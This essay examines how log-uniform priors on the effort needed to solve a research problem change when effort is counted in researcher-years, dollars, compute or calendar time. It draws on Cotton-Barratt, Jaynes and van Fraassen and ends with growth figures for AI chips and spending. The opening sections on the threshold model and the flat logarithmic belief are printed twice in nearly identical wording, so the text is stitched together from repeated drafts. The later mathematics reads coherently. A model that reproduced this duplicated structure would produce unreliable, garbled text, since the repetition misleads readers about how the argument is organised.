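# How the choice of effort measure changes what a log-uniform prior implies about unsolved problems

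## Difficulty as an unknown amount of effort

A log-uniform prior on the effort needed to solve a problem gives every doubling of effort, between a lower and an upper limit, the same chance of containing the solution. Forecasters and research funders use it when they cannot estimate how much work a problem needs, even to the nearest factor of ten.

Forecasters can measure effort in researcher-years (one researcher's work for one year), dollars, or compute (the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform). These measures grow at different rates, so the same log-uniform prior can give very different chances of a solution in the next decade, depending on which measure the forecaster uses.

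### Problems with a threshold

Owen Cotton-Barratt set out this model in 2014, in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford on how to prioritise research. Each problem has a difficulty, D, measured as an amount of effort. The problem stays entirely unsolved until total effort reaches D, when it is solved completely. D is fixed, but nobody knows it in advance, so a forecaster's probability that the problem has been solved rises smoothly as total effort increases.

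Cotton-Barratt's examples of problems of unknown difficulty include building an economically efficient fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, the 1742 claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Fusion is still an example. According to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), one company has recently broken ground on a test facility and another plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. Cotton-Barratt contrasts these problems with giving a laptop to every child, which is hard, but its cost is easy enough to estimate. Proofreading a 100,000-word book is even more predictable, because the easy and awkward pages average out. The threshold model is meant for problems that people need to solve only once and that don't resemble any familiar class of tasks.

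### Why the belief is flat on a logarithmic scale

Suppose someone thinks a problem could take anything up to ten million researcher-years. Spreading belief evenly over researcher-years puts 90% of it above one million and only 0.1% below ten thousand, which amounts to confidence that the problem is enormous, even though the even spread may look neutral. Spreading belief evenly over the logarithm of the number of researcher-years gives each order of magnitude (each factor of ten) the same share, which is closer to what a person means by having no idea of the scale.

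Cotton-Barratt gives two arguments for something like this. The first is that a person who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should hold a belief that favours no scale. This requirement leads to a power law, which after some failed effort becomes the Pareto prior, with no upper limit on the effort the problem might need. The second argument assumes less, and I think it is better for practical use.

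## Difficulty as an unknown amount of effort

A log-uniform prior on the effort needed to solve a problem gives every doubling of effort, between a lower and an upper limit, the same chance of containing the solution. It suits problems for which forecasters and research funders cannot estimate the required effort even to the nearest factor of ten.

Effort can be measured in researcher-years (one researcher's work for one year), dollars, or compute (the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform). These effort measures grow at different rates, so the same log-uniform prior can give very different chances of a solution in the next decade, depending on which measure the forecaster uses.

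### Problems with a threshold

This model comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who set it out in 2014 in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford on how to prioritise research. Each problem has a difficulty, D, which is the total effort needed to solve it. The problem remains entirely unsolved until total effort reaches D, and then it is solved completely. D is fixed, but nobody knows it in advance, so a forecaster can only estimate the probability that total effort has reached it. That probability rises smoothly as people put in more effort.

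The threshold model is for problems that people need to solve only once and that resemble no familiar class of tasks. Cotton-Barratt's examples include building an economically efficient fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, the 1742 claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Fusion is still an example. *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that one company is breaking ground on a test facility and another plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. Giving a laptop to every child, by contrast, is hard, but its cost is fairly easy to estimate. Proofreading a 100,000-word book is even more predictable, because the easy and awkward pages average out.

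### Why the belief is flat on a logarithmic scale

Suppose someone thinks a problem could take anything up to ten million researcher-years. Spreading belief evenly over researcher-years puts 90% of it above one million and only 0.1% below ten thousand, which amounts to a confident opinion that the problem is enormous. Spreading belief evenly over the logarithm of D gives each factor of ten the same share, which is closer to what people mean when they say they have no idea of the scale.

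Cotton-Barratt offers two arguments for a belief of roughly this kind. The first is that a person who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should hold a belief that favours no scale. This requirement leads to a power law and, after some effort has failed, to the Pareto prior, which has no upper limit.

The second argument rests on weaker assumptions and describes real forecasters better. They usually have scraps of evidence, too many and too messy to write down as an exact distribution, but no good idea of the order of magnitude of D. Cotton-Barratt's test for this is that, for any X, they should put no more than about 30% on D lying between X and 10X. If someone passes, their probability density over log D is probably a smooth, wide curve with a single peak. Such a curve is nearly flat over any short stretch, so a flat-topped box can approximate it. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration,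 the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. A box must span at least three and a third orders of magnitude to pass the 30% test.

This log-uniform prior isn't based on a record of how hard past problems turned out to be, but it can naturally be read as describing a collection of problems. In a companion post on whole research fields, Cotton-Barratt supposes that a field's problems are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude of difficulty, and that difficulty is unrelated to benefit. Researchers who work from the easiest problem up then get about the same benefit from every doubling of total effort. A problem picked at random from such a field would have a log-uniform difficulty.

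The pattern weakens near the end of the range. Cotton-Barratt modelled a hypothetical field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with effort divided equally among those still unsolved. If every doubling of effort brought the same benefit, the return on an extra unit would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units, but in the model it fell by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, and so a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

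A belief cannot be flat over the whole logarithmic scale. The scale has no end, and any constant height above zero, carried on forever, adds up to an infinite probability. The box therefore needs a lower limit x, where a solution first becomes plausible, and an upper limit y. Between them, the chance that the problem falls by the time total effort reaches z is the share of the box that z has covered:

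P(solved by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Sometimes a forecaster knows enough about one end of the range that the prior is not flat there. If a problem combines a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part that takes 1,000 units of effort, the total cannot be below 1,000, and many of the plausible totals may lie just above it. If a slow, repetitive method is sure to work with 100,000 units of effort, the prior has a spike at that point, and the only uncertainty is whether someone will find a quicker method.

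### What failure does to the belief

Now suppose that people have spent z on the problem and it still stands. Provided they would have recognised a solution, they have learned that D is greater than z. In the simplest case they have learned nothing else. They cut off the part of the box below z and scale up the rest until it again adds up to 1. The chance that the solution comes somewhere between z and a larger total z′ is then:

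P(solved by z′, given failure up to z) = ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z)

The lower limit, x, no longer appears. Before any work began, the chance of a solution between z and z′ was ln(z′/z)/ln(y/x), and the chance of reaching z without one was ln(y/z)/ln(y/x). Dividing the first by the second cancels ln(y/x), the only term containing x.

Suppose researchers have spent 1,000 researcher-years on a problem without solving it, and the upper limit on the effort required is 10,000,000. The remaining range, ln(y/z), is then ln(10,000), which is about 9.2, or four orders of magnitude. The next doubling, from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years, covers ln 2, or about 0.69, so the chance that it contains the solution is 0.69/9.2, or 7.5%. The next tenfold increase, to 10,000 researcher-years, has a 25% chance, and the chance reaches 50% when the total reaches 100,000.

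Two forecasters who disagree about the lower limit, x, will still agree on the 7.5%. A forecaster who set x at one researcher-year would initially have given the problem a 43% chance of being solved within the first 1,000 researcher-years, while one who set x at 100 would have given it a 20% chance. The first is more surprised by the failure, but once both have taken it into account, their forecasts are identical. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt starts the distribution at present total spending and leaves x out.

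The result still depends on the upper limit, y, but only mildly. Raising y tenfold, to 100 million researcher-years, lowers the chance of a solution in the next doubling of effort from 7.5% to 6.0%, and cutting it tenfold raises the chance to 10%. This is reassuring, since nobody knows precisely what y should be.

As failure continues, each further doubling of effort becomes more likely to bring a solution, because less of the range is left. The chance is 10% after 10,000 fruitless researcher-years, 15% after 100,000, and 30% after a million. But each doubling also takes twice as many researcher-years as the last, so the chance that one additional researcher-year brings the solution falls at first. That chance is about 1/(z ln(y/z)), which is 1 in 9,200 at the start of the example and 1 in 69,000 once the total has reached 10,000. It rises again only beyond about 3.7 million researcher-years,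 because the prior rules out a solution after y.

Using that edge also means assuming that the problem has a solution within the range. Cotton-Barratt relaxes this assumption by multiplying the formula by p, the probability of success before effort reaches y. As a rough illustration, the post sets p at 50% for fusion and y at a hundred times the resources spent so far. Spreading that 50% over two orders of magnitude gives 25% for each, the same density as in the example above, so the next doubling again has a 7.5% chance of success. With p in the formula, failure lowers the probability that the problem is solvable as well as the probability that it is easy. If the next doubling of work on fusion did not succeed, p would fall from 50% to about 46%.

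### Where the model strains

People can often see how far along a problem is, but the model leaves that out. An extra $100 for fusion today will certainly not produce a working reactor today, yet the formula gives it a small positive chance. Cotton-Barratt concedes this but argues that it matters little for deciding what to fund, because the value of extra work depends on how much sooner the solution comes over the whole future, and the near term contributes little to that sum. The omission matters more to a forecaster, who may care only about the near term. If researchers in the worked example could see that the next doubling had no chance of success, its 7.5% would move to later doublings, and the chance for the following doubling would rise to 8.1%.

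Visible progress can also be misleading, because one part of a problem may contain nearly all the difficulty, and solving the other parts then brings a full solution hardly any closer. Where a solution is clearly far off, as with sending people to other stars, Cotton-Barratt accepts that the log-uniform prior is badly wrong, or that present effort has not yet reached the lower end of its range.

The threshold model leaves out another ambiguity in failure. A team that makes no progress may be facing a hard problem, or it may have picked a bad approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this ambiguity. A solver divides effort among approaches and can spend resources to think of new ones. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the problem is either easy or hard. Only work on a valid approach can succeed, and it does so at random, at a faster rate if the problem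 is easy. Until then, the solver observes only that no approach has succeeded.

If the solver knew how hard the problem was, the best policy would be to work on each approach up to a fixed amount of effort, then drop it for good. Wu proves that when the difficulty is unknown, the best policy includes returning to abandoned approaches. Failure on a second approach makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the earlier failure becomes weaker evidence against the first approach, which may have been sound but needed more effort.

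The belief that the problem is hard does not keep rising, either. Take a solver with a single approach that has a 75% chance of being valid, even odds between easy and hard, and a success rate twice as high in the easy case. Measure effort so that a valid approach to a hard problem takes one unit on average. By Wu's formula, the belief that the problem is hard climbs from 50% to a peak of 60% after about 1.1 units of failed effort, then sinks to 53% after 3 units and almost to 50% after 5. By then the solver is nearly sure that the approach is flawed, and work on a flawed approach carries no information about the problem. (The drift back requires that hard problems be solvable. If "hard" means impossible, the belief never returns to where it began.)

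The threshold model can accommodate this if D includes the effort that people waste on flawed approaches. But updating by cutting the box at z treats every unit of failed effort as equally informative, whereas in Wu's model the hundredth year on a dead approach provides almost no information. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 researcher-years in the example went into work that could have succeeded, and that the upper limit refers to work of that kind. The remaining range is then five orders of magnitude. The next doubling of effort has a 6.0% chance of success instead of 7.5%, but it takes only 100 researcher-years of fresh work. A long record of failure on one approach is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than the total effort suggests.

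Finally, units of effort differ because some researchers are better than others and some get lucky. Cotton-Barratt expects that allowing for this would change the forecasts little, which is easy to confirm for random variation. If luck can make a problem take three times as much effort as it otherwise would, or a third as much, it spreads the prior by about half an order of magnitude in each direction. A log-uniform prior that covers several orders of magnitude stays flat on a log scale after that much spreading, except near its ends. A steady trend does not average out this way. If better tools let each generation of researchers do more in a year than the last, counting researcher-years understates recent work relative to older work, and a forecaster has a reason to count something else, such as money spent or compute used.

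## Which changes of measure leave the prior unchanged

A forecaster who switches from researcher-years to dollars can translate a belief by working out how many dollars correspond to each number of researcher-years, then giving each range of dollars the probability of the matching range of researcher-years. The translated belief gives the same forecasts as the original. This works for any belief and any pair of measures because, as the physicist Edwin Jaynes pointed out in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), the rules of probability determine how a belief must transform when the variable changes.

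The old and new forecasts can differ if the forecaster assumes a log-uniform prior in dollars, because that was the rule in researcher-years, instead of translating the old prior into dollars. The forecasts are guaranteed to match only if the translated prior is also log-uniform and has the same limits as the new one. Whether it does depends on the mathematical relation between the two measures.

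### Changing the unit

Rescaling multiplies every amount by the same constant, c. A problem that takes 1,000 researcher-years takes 12,000 researcher-months, and the effort spent so far and the upper limit convert in the same way. The chance of a solution between the present total, z, and a later total, z′, becomes:

ln(cz′/cz) / ln(cy/cz) = ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z)

The constant cancels inside each ratio, so the next doubling in the worked example has a 7.5% chance of success in either unit.

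Laplace's rule of succession, one of the oldest forecasting rules, lacks this property because its answer depends on how time is divided into trials. After S successes in T trials, the rule puts the probability of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, describe two seismologists who have recorded ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33%. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 48%. Dividing the decade into ever smaller trials pushes the answer towards 50%. Both seismologists start by spreading belief evenly over the probability of an earthquake per trial, but their trials differ in length, so they start with different beliefs about how often earthquakes happen.

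Jaynes required that a prior not depend on the choice of units, and asked which priors meet that requirement. His original argument concerns an unknown rate that two observers measure with watches running at different speeds, but it works equally well for difficulty. Suppose one forecaster measures difficulty in researcher-years and has a probability density f over it. A second forecaster has a density h and uses a unit c times smaller, so a difficulty of D in the first forecaster's units is cD in the second's.

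If the two hold the same belief, they must put the same probability on the same small range of difficulties. The range is c times as wide in the second forecaster's unit, so f(D) = c h(cD). Jaynes then adds the assumption of ignorance. If neither forecaster knows anything about the scale of the problem, they are in the same state of knowledge, and two people in the same state of knowledge should write down the same function. So h = f, and:

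f(D) = c f(cD), for every D and every c

Setting D to 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c. The density must therefore be proportional to 1/D. Its integral between two amounts a and b is ln(b/a) times a constant, so every doubling gets the same probability.

Cotton-Barratt's argument from ignorance arrived at a power law from a weaker requirement, that changing the unit preserve the shape of the density. If the density is proportional to D^(−a), changing the unit multiplies it by the constant c^(1−a), which leaves its shape the same for any a. The constant equals 1 only when a = 1, which gives the log-uniform prior. Someone who cares only about the shape can reasonably accept other values of a too.

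The limits x and y, which keep the total probability finite, express knowledge about scale. A forecaster who rules out anything above 10 million researcher-years isn't ignorant in Jaynes's sense, and must convert that limit to 120 million when switching to researcher-months.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, raises the more basic objection that someone completely ignorant would believe any outcome that is neither certain nor impossible to the same degree as each of the separate possibilities that make it up. No probability distribution allows this, since the probabilities of the parts must add up to the probability of the whole. If Norton is right, a log-uniform prior expresses the definite opinion that every order of magnitude within the limits is equally likely, and a forecaster needs a reason to hold it. Cotton-Barratt's second argument, from scraps of messy evidence, provides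 one that doesn't depend on complete ignorance.

### Measures that grow at different steady rates

The prior also stays log-uniform when the effort measure is replaced by a power of itself. This covers the change from researcher-years to dollars or compute if both totals grow steadily. Harold Jeffreys, author of *Theory of Probability* (1939), defended the 1/D form for positive quantities on this ground. Some ways of measuring the charge of an electron yield the charge, e, and others yield e², and a physicist's prior should not depend on which method is used. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) traces the argument back to work by Lhoste in 1923.

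Write D₁ for the difficulty in one measure and D₂ for the difficulty in another, and suppose that D₂ = kD₁^m for some constants k and m. Taking logarithms gives:

ln D₂ = ln k + m ln D₁

On a logarithmic scale the change shifts the whole belief by ln k and stretches it by m. A flat box stays flat when stretched, so the belief is still log-uniform, but its range is m times as wide. The limits become kx^m and ky^m, and the chance that the problem falls by the time effort reaches z becomes m ln(z/x) / (m ln(y/x)). The m cancels, and every probability is as it was. (The exponent can be negative. A rate is the reciprocal of a waiting time, so m = −1, which is why Jaynes's result for rates carries over to amounts.)

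Electron charges are related by a power because of the physics. Effort measures are related by a power if their totals grow exponentially. Let the total in measure 1 grow at a rate g₁ and the total in measure 2 at a rate g₂, where each rate is the yearly increase in the logarithm of the total. After t years the totals have grown by factors of e^(g₁t) and e^(g₂t). If the first factor is r, then t = ln r / g₁, and the second factor is:

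e^(g₂ ln r / g₁) = r^(g₂/g₁)

So the relation is a power, with m = g₂/g₁.

If researcher-years grow 10% a year, dollars 30% and compute 2.5-fold, their continuous growth rates are ln 1.1, ln 1.3 and ln 2.5, or about 0.095, 0.262 and 0.916. The ratio of growth rates, m, is 2.75 for converting researcher-years to dollars and 9.6 for converting them to compute. Researcher-years double in 7.3 years, while dollars rise 6.7-fold and compute about 780-fold. If a researcher-year always cost the same, dollars would be a rescaling of researcher-years, with m equal to 1. Here m is larger for dollars because spending per researcher-year rises by 18% a year.

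Four orders of magnitude of researcher-years therefore correspond to 11 orders of magnitude of dollars and 38 of compute. A forecaster who uses those widths will make the same forecasts in all three measures, but one who assumes that four orders of magnitude remain in each measure will make three different forecasts. Researcher-years grow only 2.6-fold while compute grows by four orders of magnitude, so assuming that four orders remain in compute implies a chance of success per year nearly ten times as high as assuming that four remain in researcher-years.

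Under steady growth, a log-uniform prior stays log-uniform when the measure changes, and the forecasts change only if the forecaster reuses a width from another measure. It is therefore misleading to say without qualification that log-uniform priors are not invariant under a change of measure.

The translation between researcher-years and compute assumes one expected history. It gives the amount of compute people will have used by the time researcher-years reach a certain total, but it doesn't show whether compute could have replaced the researchers. If a funder doubles spending on compute and hires nobody, the two totals no longer follow the expected relationship, and the forecaster has to decide which of them the problem depends on.

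### The cube factory

A puzzle from the philosophy of probability makes a good test because its measures are related in an obvious way. In *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen (1989) describes a factory that makes iron cubes with sides of at most 2 centimetres, and asks for the chance that a cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre. A uniform prior over side length gives one half, over face area a quarter, and over volume an eighth, although all three measures describe the same cubes.

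If the sides instead run from 1 to 2 centimetres, belief spread evenly over length gives a 50% chance that a side is at most 1.5 centimetres. Volumes then run from 1 to 8 cubic centimetres, and a side of 1.5 makes a volume of 3.375, so belief spread evenly over volume gives a chance of 2.375/7, or 34%. A log-uniform belief about length gives ln 1.5 / ln 2, or 58.5%. A log-uniform belief about volume gives ln 3.375 / ln 8 = 3 ln 1.5 / (3 ln 2), which is also 58.5% because the exponent m, here 3, cancels as before.

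The factory also shows what goes wrong when someone reuses the width of one measure's range for another. If the sides run from 1 to 2, the volumes run from 1 to 8, and the log-uniform chance that a side is at most 1.1 is 13.8%. Someone who assumed that the volumes also run from 1 to 2 would calculate the chance that a volume is at most 1.331 and get 41.3%, three times the correct figure. Assuming that researcher-years and compute both span four orders of magnitude can be the same mistake. It is harder to notice because no rule of geometry fixes how much compute goes with ten million researcher-years. A forecaster may have separate evidence for each limit, but then the two beliefs conflict and at least one of the limits needs revising.

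The log-uniform prior fails for van Fraassen's original factory, where sides range from zero to 2 centimetres, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and a uniform distribution can't cover an infinite range. Replacing zero with a small positive lower limit doesn't help much. With a limit of a thousandth of a centimetre, the chance of a side of at most 1 centimetre is 91%. With a limit of a millionth it is 95%, and it approaches 100% as the limit shrinks. Length and volume still give the same probability at each limit, but that probability depends on an arbitrary choice of limit. Van Fraassen therefore grants that the method works "wonderfully well" only for ranges that exclude zero.

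This restriction matters little once people have worked on a problem and failed, because the forecast then no longer depends on the lower limit. If nobody has yet attempted the problem, the lower limit matters a great deal, and there may be no good way to choose it.

Some changes of measure alter a log-uniform prior even when neither measure can be zero. Van Fraassen takes an example from Richard von Mises, in which a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of wine and water, with at least 1 of each. A log-uniform prior on water's share of the whole gives a 27% chance that at least half is water, while a log-uniform prior on the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. The two disagree because converting the ratio to the share involves addition, and logarithms turn powers into multiples but do not simplify sums in the same way. Van Fraassen concludes from this conflict that symmetry alone cannot fix a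 probability in advance of evidence.

Forecasters face a version of this when they decide which work to count. Suppose one forecaster counts 1,000 researcher-years of work on a problem, and another also counts 1,000 researcher-years of earlier work in a neighbouring field. Every total in the second count, including the prior's upper limit, is then 1,000 higher. The next 1,000 researcher-years double the first forecaster's total but raise the second's by only half. If each uses a log-uniform prior, the chance of solving the problem during that additional work is 7.5% for the first and 4.8% for the second. The difference shrinks as new work greatly exceeds the disputed 1,000 researcher-years, so it matters most for young fields, where it is also hardest to decide which work belongs to the field.

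Jeffreys found a rule for choosing priors that gives equivalent results under every smooth change of variable. As Robert and colleagues explain, it builds the prior from Fisher information, which describes how sharply the data distinguish between nearby values of the unknown. The rule can't be used here because it needs data whose probabilities vary smoothly with the unknown, and in the threshold model the chance of having solved the problem jumps from 0 to 1 when effort reaches D.

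### Calendar time

Time is another possible measure, and the natural one when nothing else accumulates. For earthquakes, Sevilla and Erdil replace Laplace's rule with a formula that starts from the 1/λ prior on the yearly rate, λ. If T years have passed since the last earthquake, the probability of no earthquake in the next t years is T/(T + t). In their example, 7 years after Chile's last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more, the chance of another within 7.5 years is 52%. The answer is the same in years, months or days, but it can change if effort is measured in hours of research instead, because the number of hours worked per year is rarely constant.

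If the same number of people work on a problem every year, total effort is proportional to the years they have spent, and time is just a rescaling of effort. If effort grows exponentially, the relation is exponential too. The total t years from now is ze^(gt), so a problem that falls at that point has:

ln D = ln z + gt

A prior that is uniform over ln D is then uniform over time t. If four orders of magnitude remain and total researcher-years grow 10% a year, the total reaches the upper limit in 97 years, and the solution is equally likely to come in any of those years.

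A log-uniform belief about time spreads probability over the years differently from a log-uniform belief about effort. Suppose work began 50 years ago, and a forecaster spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of the total time the problem will take, from 50 years to 147. The limits are then the same as before. Yet the chance of a solution in the next decade is 16.9%, against 10.3% under the log-uniform belief about effort, and the chance of one in the last decade of the range is 6.6% instead of 10.3%. Under the belief about time, each year is less likely to bring a solution than the one before, even though more people are working on the problem.

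The log-uniform belief about time also depends on when the clock starts. If the forecaster instead dates the start of work to 100 years ago and keeps the same end date, the chance of a solution in the next decade falls from 16.9% to 14.1%. A flat belief over future dates doesn't depend on the start date. Van Fraassen explains the mathematics. Up to a constant factor, length is the only measure of an interval that stays the same when both ends shift by the same amount, and the logarithm of the ratio between the ends is the only one that stays the same when both are multiplied by the same amount. Under exponential growth, multiplying effort by a fixed amount takes a fixed number of years. Doubling researcher-years takes 7.3 years whether the total is a thousand or a million, so a log-uniform belief about total effort implies a flat belief about the date.

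### When growth rates change

The power relation between two effort measures holds only while both growth rates stay constant, or at least keep the same ratio. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to have the chance of success per year. The failure formula makes it approximately:

g / ln(y/z)

The chance per year of solving the problem is g, the yearly increase in the natural log of cumulative effort, divided by the log range that remains. Suppose cumulative compute has been growing 40% a year and starts growing 2.5-fold a year, while cumulative researcher-years keep growing 10% a year. If effort is measured in compute, g rises from 0.34 to 0.92, and the chance per year rises 2.7-fold. If it is measured in researcher-years, the jump in compute growth doesn't change the chance per year.

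Choosing different limits can't fix this. The limits enter only through ln(y/z), which is the same just before and just after the jump, so they cancel out of the 2.7. If a forecaster gave compute a remaining range 3.5 times as wide as that for researcher-years, the two measures would agree before the jump but disagree by a factor of 2.7 afterwards. Making the range 9.6 times as wide would move the same disagreement to before the jump.

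On a graph of compute against researcher-years, with both on logarithmic scales, steady growth appears as a straight line, and a log-uniform prior in one measure is also log-uniform in the other. The jump in growth appears as a kink, where the slope rises from 3.5 to 9.6. If a prior that is log-uniform in compute is converted to researcher-years across the kink, its density on the log scale is 2.7 times as high after the kink as before it, so the prior is no longer log-uniform. A forecaster therefore has to choose which measure the prior is log-uniform in. Jaynes thought the question of priors should be put in much the same way, by asking for which variable a given form of prior holds.

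A slowdown has the opposite effect, and some slowdown seems unavoidable. At 10% a year, researcher-years take 97 years to grow by four orders of magnitude, and compute would have to grow 2.5-fold every year to gain 38 orders of magnitude in that time. It's hard to imagine where that much compute would come from. So even if both measures are growing steadily now, the line relating them probably bends within the range. Log-uniform beliefs in researcher-years and in compute can agree while the present growth rates last, but they will disagree about the decades after that.

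## How researchers, spending and compute accumulate

In these formulas, g is the growth rate of all the effort that people have ever put into a problem. Organisations seldom publish that total. They publish their headcount, last year's spending or last quarter's chip sales, so a forecaster needs to know how yearly amounts build up into a total.

### Why recent years dominate

Let r be the present flow of effort per year, and suppose it has always grown at the rate g. The flow s years ago was then re^(−gs), and adding up the whole past gives a simple result:

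z = r/g

The total is a fixed multiple of the flow, so the two grow at the same rate, as Cotton-Barratt points out for research funding. In the worked example, people have put 1,000 researcher-years into the problem, and that total grows 10% a year. The formula implies that about 95 people are working on it now.

Effort from more than n years ago adds up to re^(−gn)/g, which is a share e^(−gn) of the total, so the last n years hold a share of 1 − e^(−gn). The table applies this last formula to the illustrative growth rates.

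| Effort measure | Growth per year | Total, in years of work at the present rate | Share from the last ten years | Period that holds the latest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 10% | 10.5 | 61% | 7.3 years |
| Dollars | 30% | 3.8 | 93% | 2.6 years |
| Compute | 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 99.99% | 9 months |

The last column is also the doubling time, because the total was half its present size one doubling ago.

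Cotton-Barratt works in whole years instead. If R is the spending in the latest year and f is the yearly growth, the total is R/(1 − 1/(1+f)), or roughly R/f when f is small. For researcher-years, the exact formula gives 11 times the latest year's effort and the rough one gives 10, which is close enough. For compute, they give 1.67 and 0.67 times. A total can't be smaller than the latest year's amount, so 0.67 is impossible, and anyone working with compute needs the exact formula or the logarithmic rate g.

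In computer hardware, old contributions quickly become a small share of the total. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that the total computing power available from Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that pace, half of the total is less than ten months old. Epoch also finds that older generations of chips fall below half of the total around four years after their introduction. Both can be true because Nvidia keeps selling a generation long after its launch, so much of an old generation's computing power comes from recently sold chips.

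### The date at which counting starts

Since early effort is such a small part of the total, a forecaster doesn't need to know exactly when work on a problem began. In his 2021 forecast of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson counts from 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research, and tries 2000 as an alternative. If effort had always grown at the illustrative rates, a forecaster who ignored everything before 2000 would leave out 8% of the researcher-years to date, 0.1% of the dollars and less than one part in ten billion of the compute.

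The difference is even smaller on a logarithmic scale. With four orders of magnitude left, leaving out 8% of past researcher-years lengthens the remaining range by less than 1%. Which work is counted can matter more, because a wider definition of the field adds recent work as well as old.

The start date does matter in a young field. Cumulative effort always grows at the rate r/z, the present flow divided by the total so far. If a field began only five years ago and its yearly effort has grown 10% a year since, z is much smaller than r/g, and the total is growing 2.6 times as fast as the flow. A forecaster who applied the 10% rate to the total would badly underestimate its growth.

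### When the flow speeds up or stops growing

The ratio r/z also shows how long a total takes to respond when the flow's growth rate changes. Suppose a field's yearly compute has long grown 40% a year and then starts growing 2.5-fold a year. The growth rate of its cumulative compute is 0.34 at the change, 0.54 after one year, 0.72 after two and 0.83 after three, and it approaches 0.92. On a graph of compute against researcher-years, the sharp kink in the earlier example would therefore be a bend spread over several years.

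If the flow stops growing but work continues, the total rises by the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Its growth rate halves after 1/g years, which is 10.5 years for researcher-years but only 13 months for compute. The faster a measure was growing before the flow levelled off, the sooner its growth rate halves.

### Flow, total and largest project

"Effort" can mean the work done in a year, all the work done so far, or the size of the largest single project to date. The choice makes little difference as long as growth is steady. If the largest project always uses the same fraction of a year's compute, its size grows at the same rate as the yearly amount and the total, so switching between measures only multiplies effort by a constant.

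Annual compute, the compute used by the largest project to date, and cumulative compute diverge when annual compute stops growing. If the world uses as much compute each year as it does now, and no project takes a larger share than before, the first two stay constant. Cumulative compute still rises 92% in the first year and 48% in the second.

The record for the largest AI data centre grows in jumps, even during a boom. In Epoch AI's series, it reached the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in early September 2024 and 200,000 in mid-February 2025. It did not grow in the five and a half months between, although the world's data centres kept computing. Since August 2024, the record has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The compute used to train the most notable AI models, which also tracks individual projects, grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010, according to *Trends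 in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

A company can cut the compute for its leading project without using much less overall. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes how the company restricted work on its new Astra models in August after finding evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to training and testing Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers assigned more processors to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline, so the total across the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

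Total effort is the natural measure if old work still helps with the problem, and the size of the largest project is if one big enough attempt would solve it regardless of earlier work. Davidson uses the total for researcher-years and the largest systems for compute. In that forecast, if no new system used more compute than the current record, the compute measure would stop growing but the researcher measure would not.

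### Measured growth in computing power

The illustrative rate for compute matches the newest estimate of growth in chip sales. Juniewicz and You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There is some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

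Chip sales, however, have to be accumulated twice to give cumulative compute. Each quarter's sales add to the stock of chips in use, and cumulative compute is the sum of all the operations that stock has performed. Under steady growth, sales, stock and cumulative compute therefore all grow at the same rate. When the growth rate of sales changes, the growth rate of the stock lags behind it, and that of cumulative compute lags further.

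This explains why estimates that look contradictory can all be right. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (2026), estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the surge of 2023. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year alone. The accumulation formula gives a similar figure, 2.7-fold for the year to mid-2026, if sales grew sixfold a year until the start of 2024 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards. Cumulative operations, which accumulate from the stock in turn, should still be growing somewhat faster than the stock.

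These series measure the chips' peak capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second into H100 equivalents, and the world total at the time was more than 15 million. Chips in use run below their peak. If they always run at the same fraction of it, the difference is a constant factor and cancels, but if operators learn to keep them busier, actual compute grows faster than capacity.

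A larger gap lies between the world's AI compute and the compute that goes into research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Their compute can grow faster than the world's only as long as their share can keep rising. If laboratories with a quarter of the total tripled their compute every year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would use all of it in less than eight years. Their growth would have to slow long before then unless chip production sped up. Epoch AI notes that this would require dramatic economic changes, with AI capital spending already near $1 trillion a year.

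### Measured growth in spending and headcount

Spending on AI hardware has grown much faster than the illustrative 30% for dollars. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending grows about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. At an annual rate of $40 billion and steady fourfold growth, the accumulation formula gives Anthropic's total compute spending to date as about $29 billion, three quarters of it in the past twelve months.

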